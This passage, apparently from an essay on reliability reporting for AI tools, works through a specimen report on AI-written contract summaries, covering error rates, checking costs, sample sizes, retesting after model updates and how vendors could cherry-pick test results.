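|---|---|
| Task | A one-page summary of a supplier contract for a business client |
| Case mix | 300 contracts in English, a random sample of the firm's files from the past three years: 270 of up to 60 pages and 30 longer ones |
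| Version and date | Product, model, effort level and prompt, as of November 2026; the report expires if any of them changes |
| Error rate | 12 of 300 summaries had an error that could cost the client money: 4% (95% interval about 2% to 7%) |
| Error rate by length | Up to 60 pages: 8 of 270 (3%); longer: 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Severity | 2 severe errors (about $20,000 each), 6 moderate ($3,000) and 4 minor ($500) |
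| Omissions | 8 of the 12 errors were missing clauses; the other 4 were misstatements |
| Detectability | Lawyers doing a normal $100 check caught 9 of the 12; they missed 1 severe and 2 moderate errors, all omissions |
| When to check | Always compare the termination, renewal and liability clauses with the contract; read contracts of more than 60 pages in full; don't routinely check summaries for low-stakes internal use |

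The details change what the lawyer should do. The 12 errors would cost $60,000 in total, an average of $5,000 each, as in the earlier example. Without any checks, that comes to $200 per summary. The normal check catches 75% of the errors, but the three it misses account for $26,000 of the losses. With the check, the average cost is therefore

$100 + $26,000 / 300 = $187.

That is barely better than not checking. Suppose both severe errors were in the termination, renewal or liability clauses. If comparing only those clauses takes $40 of the lawyer's time and catches both, the other ten errors would be missed, but they cost only $20,000 in total, so the average cost falls to $107. A lawyer who knew only that the model was "96% accurate" couldn't have worked out that the shorter check was better.

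The report also helps lawyers who check too much. If an error in an internal summary costs $500 and 4% of summaries contain one, errors cost an average of $20 per summary, so a $100 check isn't worth it.

Some of these entries are much less certain than others. Two severe errors in 300 summaries are consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The lawyers' 75% detection rate comes from only 12 errors, so the real figure could be as low as 43% or as high as 95%. A firm could measure detection more precisely by planting errors in good summaries, as researchers did in the trials with doctors in Pakistan. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

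### How many cases are enough?

The 3/n rule of thumb comes from a short calculation. If a model's true error rate is p, and its errors are independent, the chance of n summaries in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The target of about 135 clean summaries, for a checking threshold of 2.2%, assumes that the lawyer finds every error. If the lawyer finds only 90% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.9n), and the target rises to about 150.

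Requiring 135 cases with no errors is a harsh test, because even a very good tool will often make one mistake. Allowing a few errors makes the test fairer but requires more cases. Each row in the table gives about the same assurance that the error rate is below 2.2%.

| Errors allowed | Summaries needed | Chance that a 99% reliable tool passes | Chance that a 99.5% reliable tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
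| 0 | 135 | 26% | 51% |
| 1 | 215 | 37% | 71% |
| 2 | 285 | 46% | 83% |
| 3 | 350 | 54% | 90% |

A firm that requires all 135 test summaries to be error-free will reject a 99% reliable tool about three times in four, and then pay for checks it doesn't need. Before testing, the firm should decide how many errors to allow, because adding summaries until the result looks good gives weaker assurance than the table indicates.

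Showing that a tool does need checking takes far fewer cases. If it makes three errors in 20 summaries, a professional can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is above 4%.

### Making reports affordable and honest

Testing the model on 135 summaries costs $13,500 at $100 per check. If the model is 99% reliable, skipping the check saves $55 on each later summary, which recovers the cost of the test after about 245 summaries. A lawyer who summarizes two contracts a week would need more than two years to reach that number, and by then the test would be badly out of date.

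But a lawyer who already checks every summary can get most of this information with little extra work by writing down what each check finds. Nonalgorithmic gives a medical example of how useful such records can be. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, an AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been right to leave doubtful requests to a person, but skipping the review would have changed the result for more than one request in five.

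Fast updates are a harder problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and a report on one doesn't establish how well the other works. The first test is the most expensive because lawyers have to read each contract and write down what a good summary should contain, but they can reuse those notes to grade a new version's summaries of the same contracts. A retest with 50 contracts would probably catch a serious decline. Even if it found no errors, though, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the result wouldn't justify dropping the checks.

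Vendors could also game the reports. A tool with a true error rate of 2.2% has a 5% chance of getting through 135 summaries without an error. If a vendor runs 20 such tests on different contracts, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one error-free result to advertise. Registering each test in advance would make this harder, because buyers could ask for the results of the other 19. Keeping the test contracts private also helps, as NOHARM did with most of its cases.

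Even a well-run test can mislead a lawyer whose contracts differ from those in the sample. In the specimen, only 10% of contracts are longer than 60 pages. If half of a lawyer's contracts are that long, the expected error rate is about 8%, twice the reported average. The lawyer can calculate this when results are reported by length, but the test included only 30 long contracts, so the true error rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%. A lawyer who mostly handles long contracts would need a test with many more of them.

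Vendors have little reason to publish task-level reliability reports voluntarily. A vendor that admits to a 4% error rate could lose customers to a competitor that advertises only its exam score. Law firms and hospitals could change that by asking every vendor for the same report before they buy, or by testing the tools themselves and sharing the results.

Many users will ignore the details, as ONC says doctors did with source attributes. The people who choose and monitor tools need every row of the specimen, but a lawyer with a summary due that evening needs only the last row. That row should appear next to the summary, ideally with the termination, renewal and liability clauses already open. Showing "96% accurate" there instead would give the lawyer another headline score.
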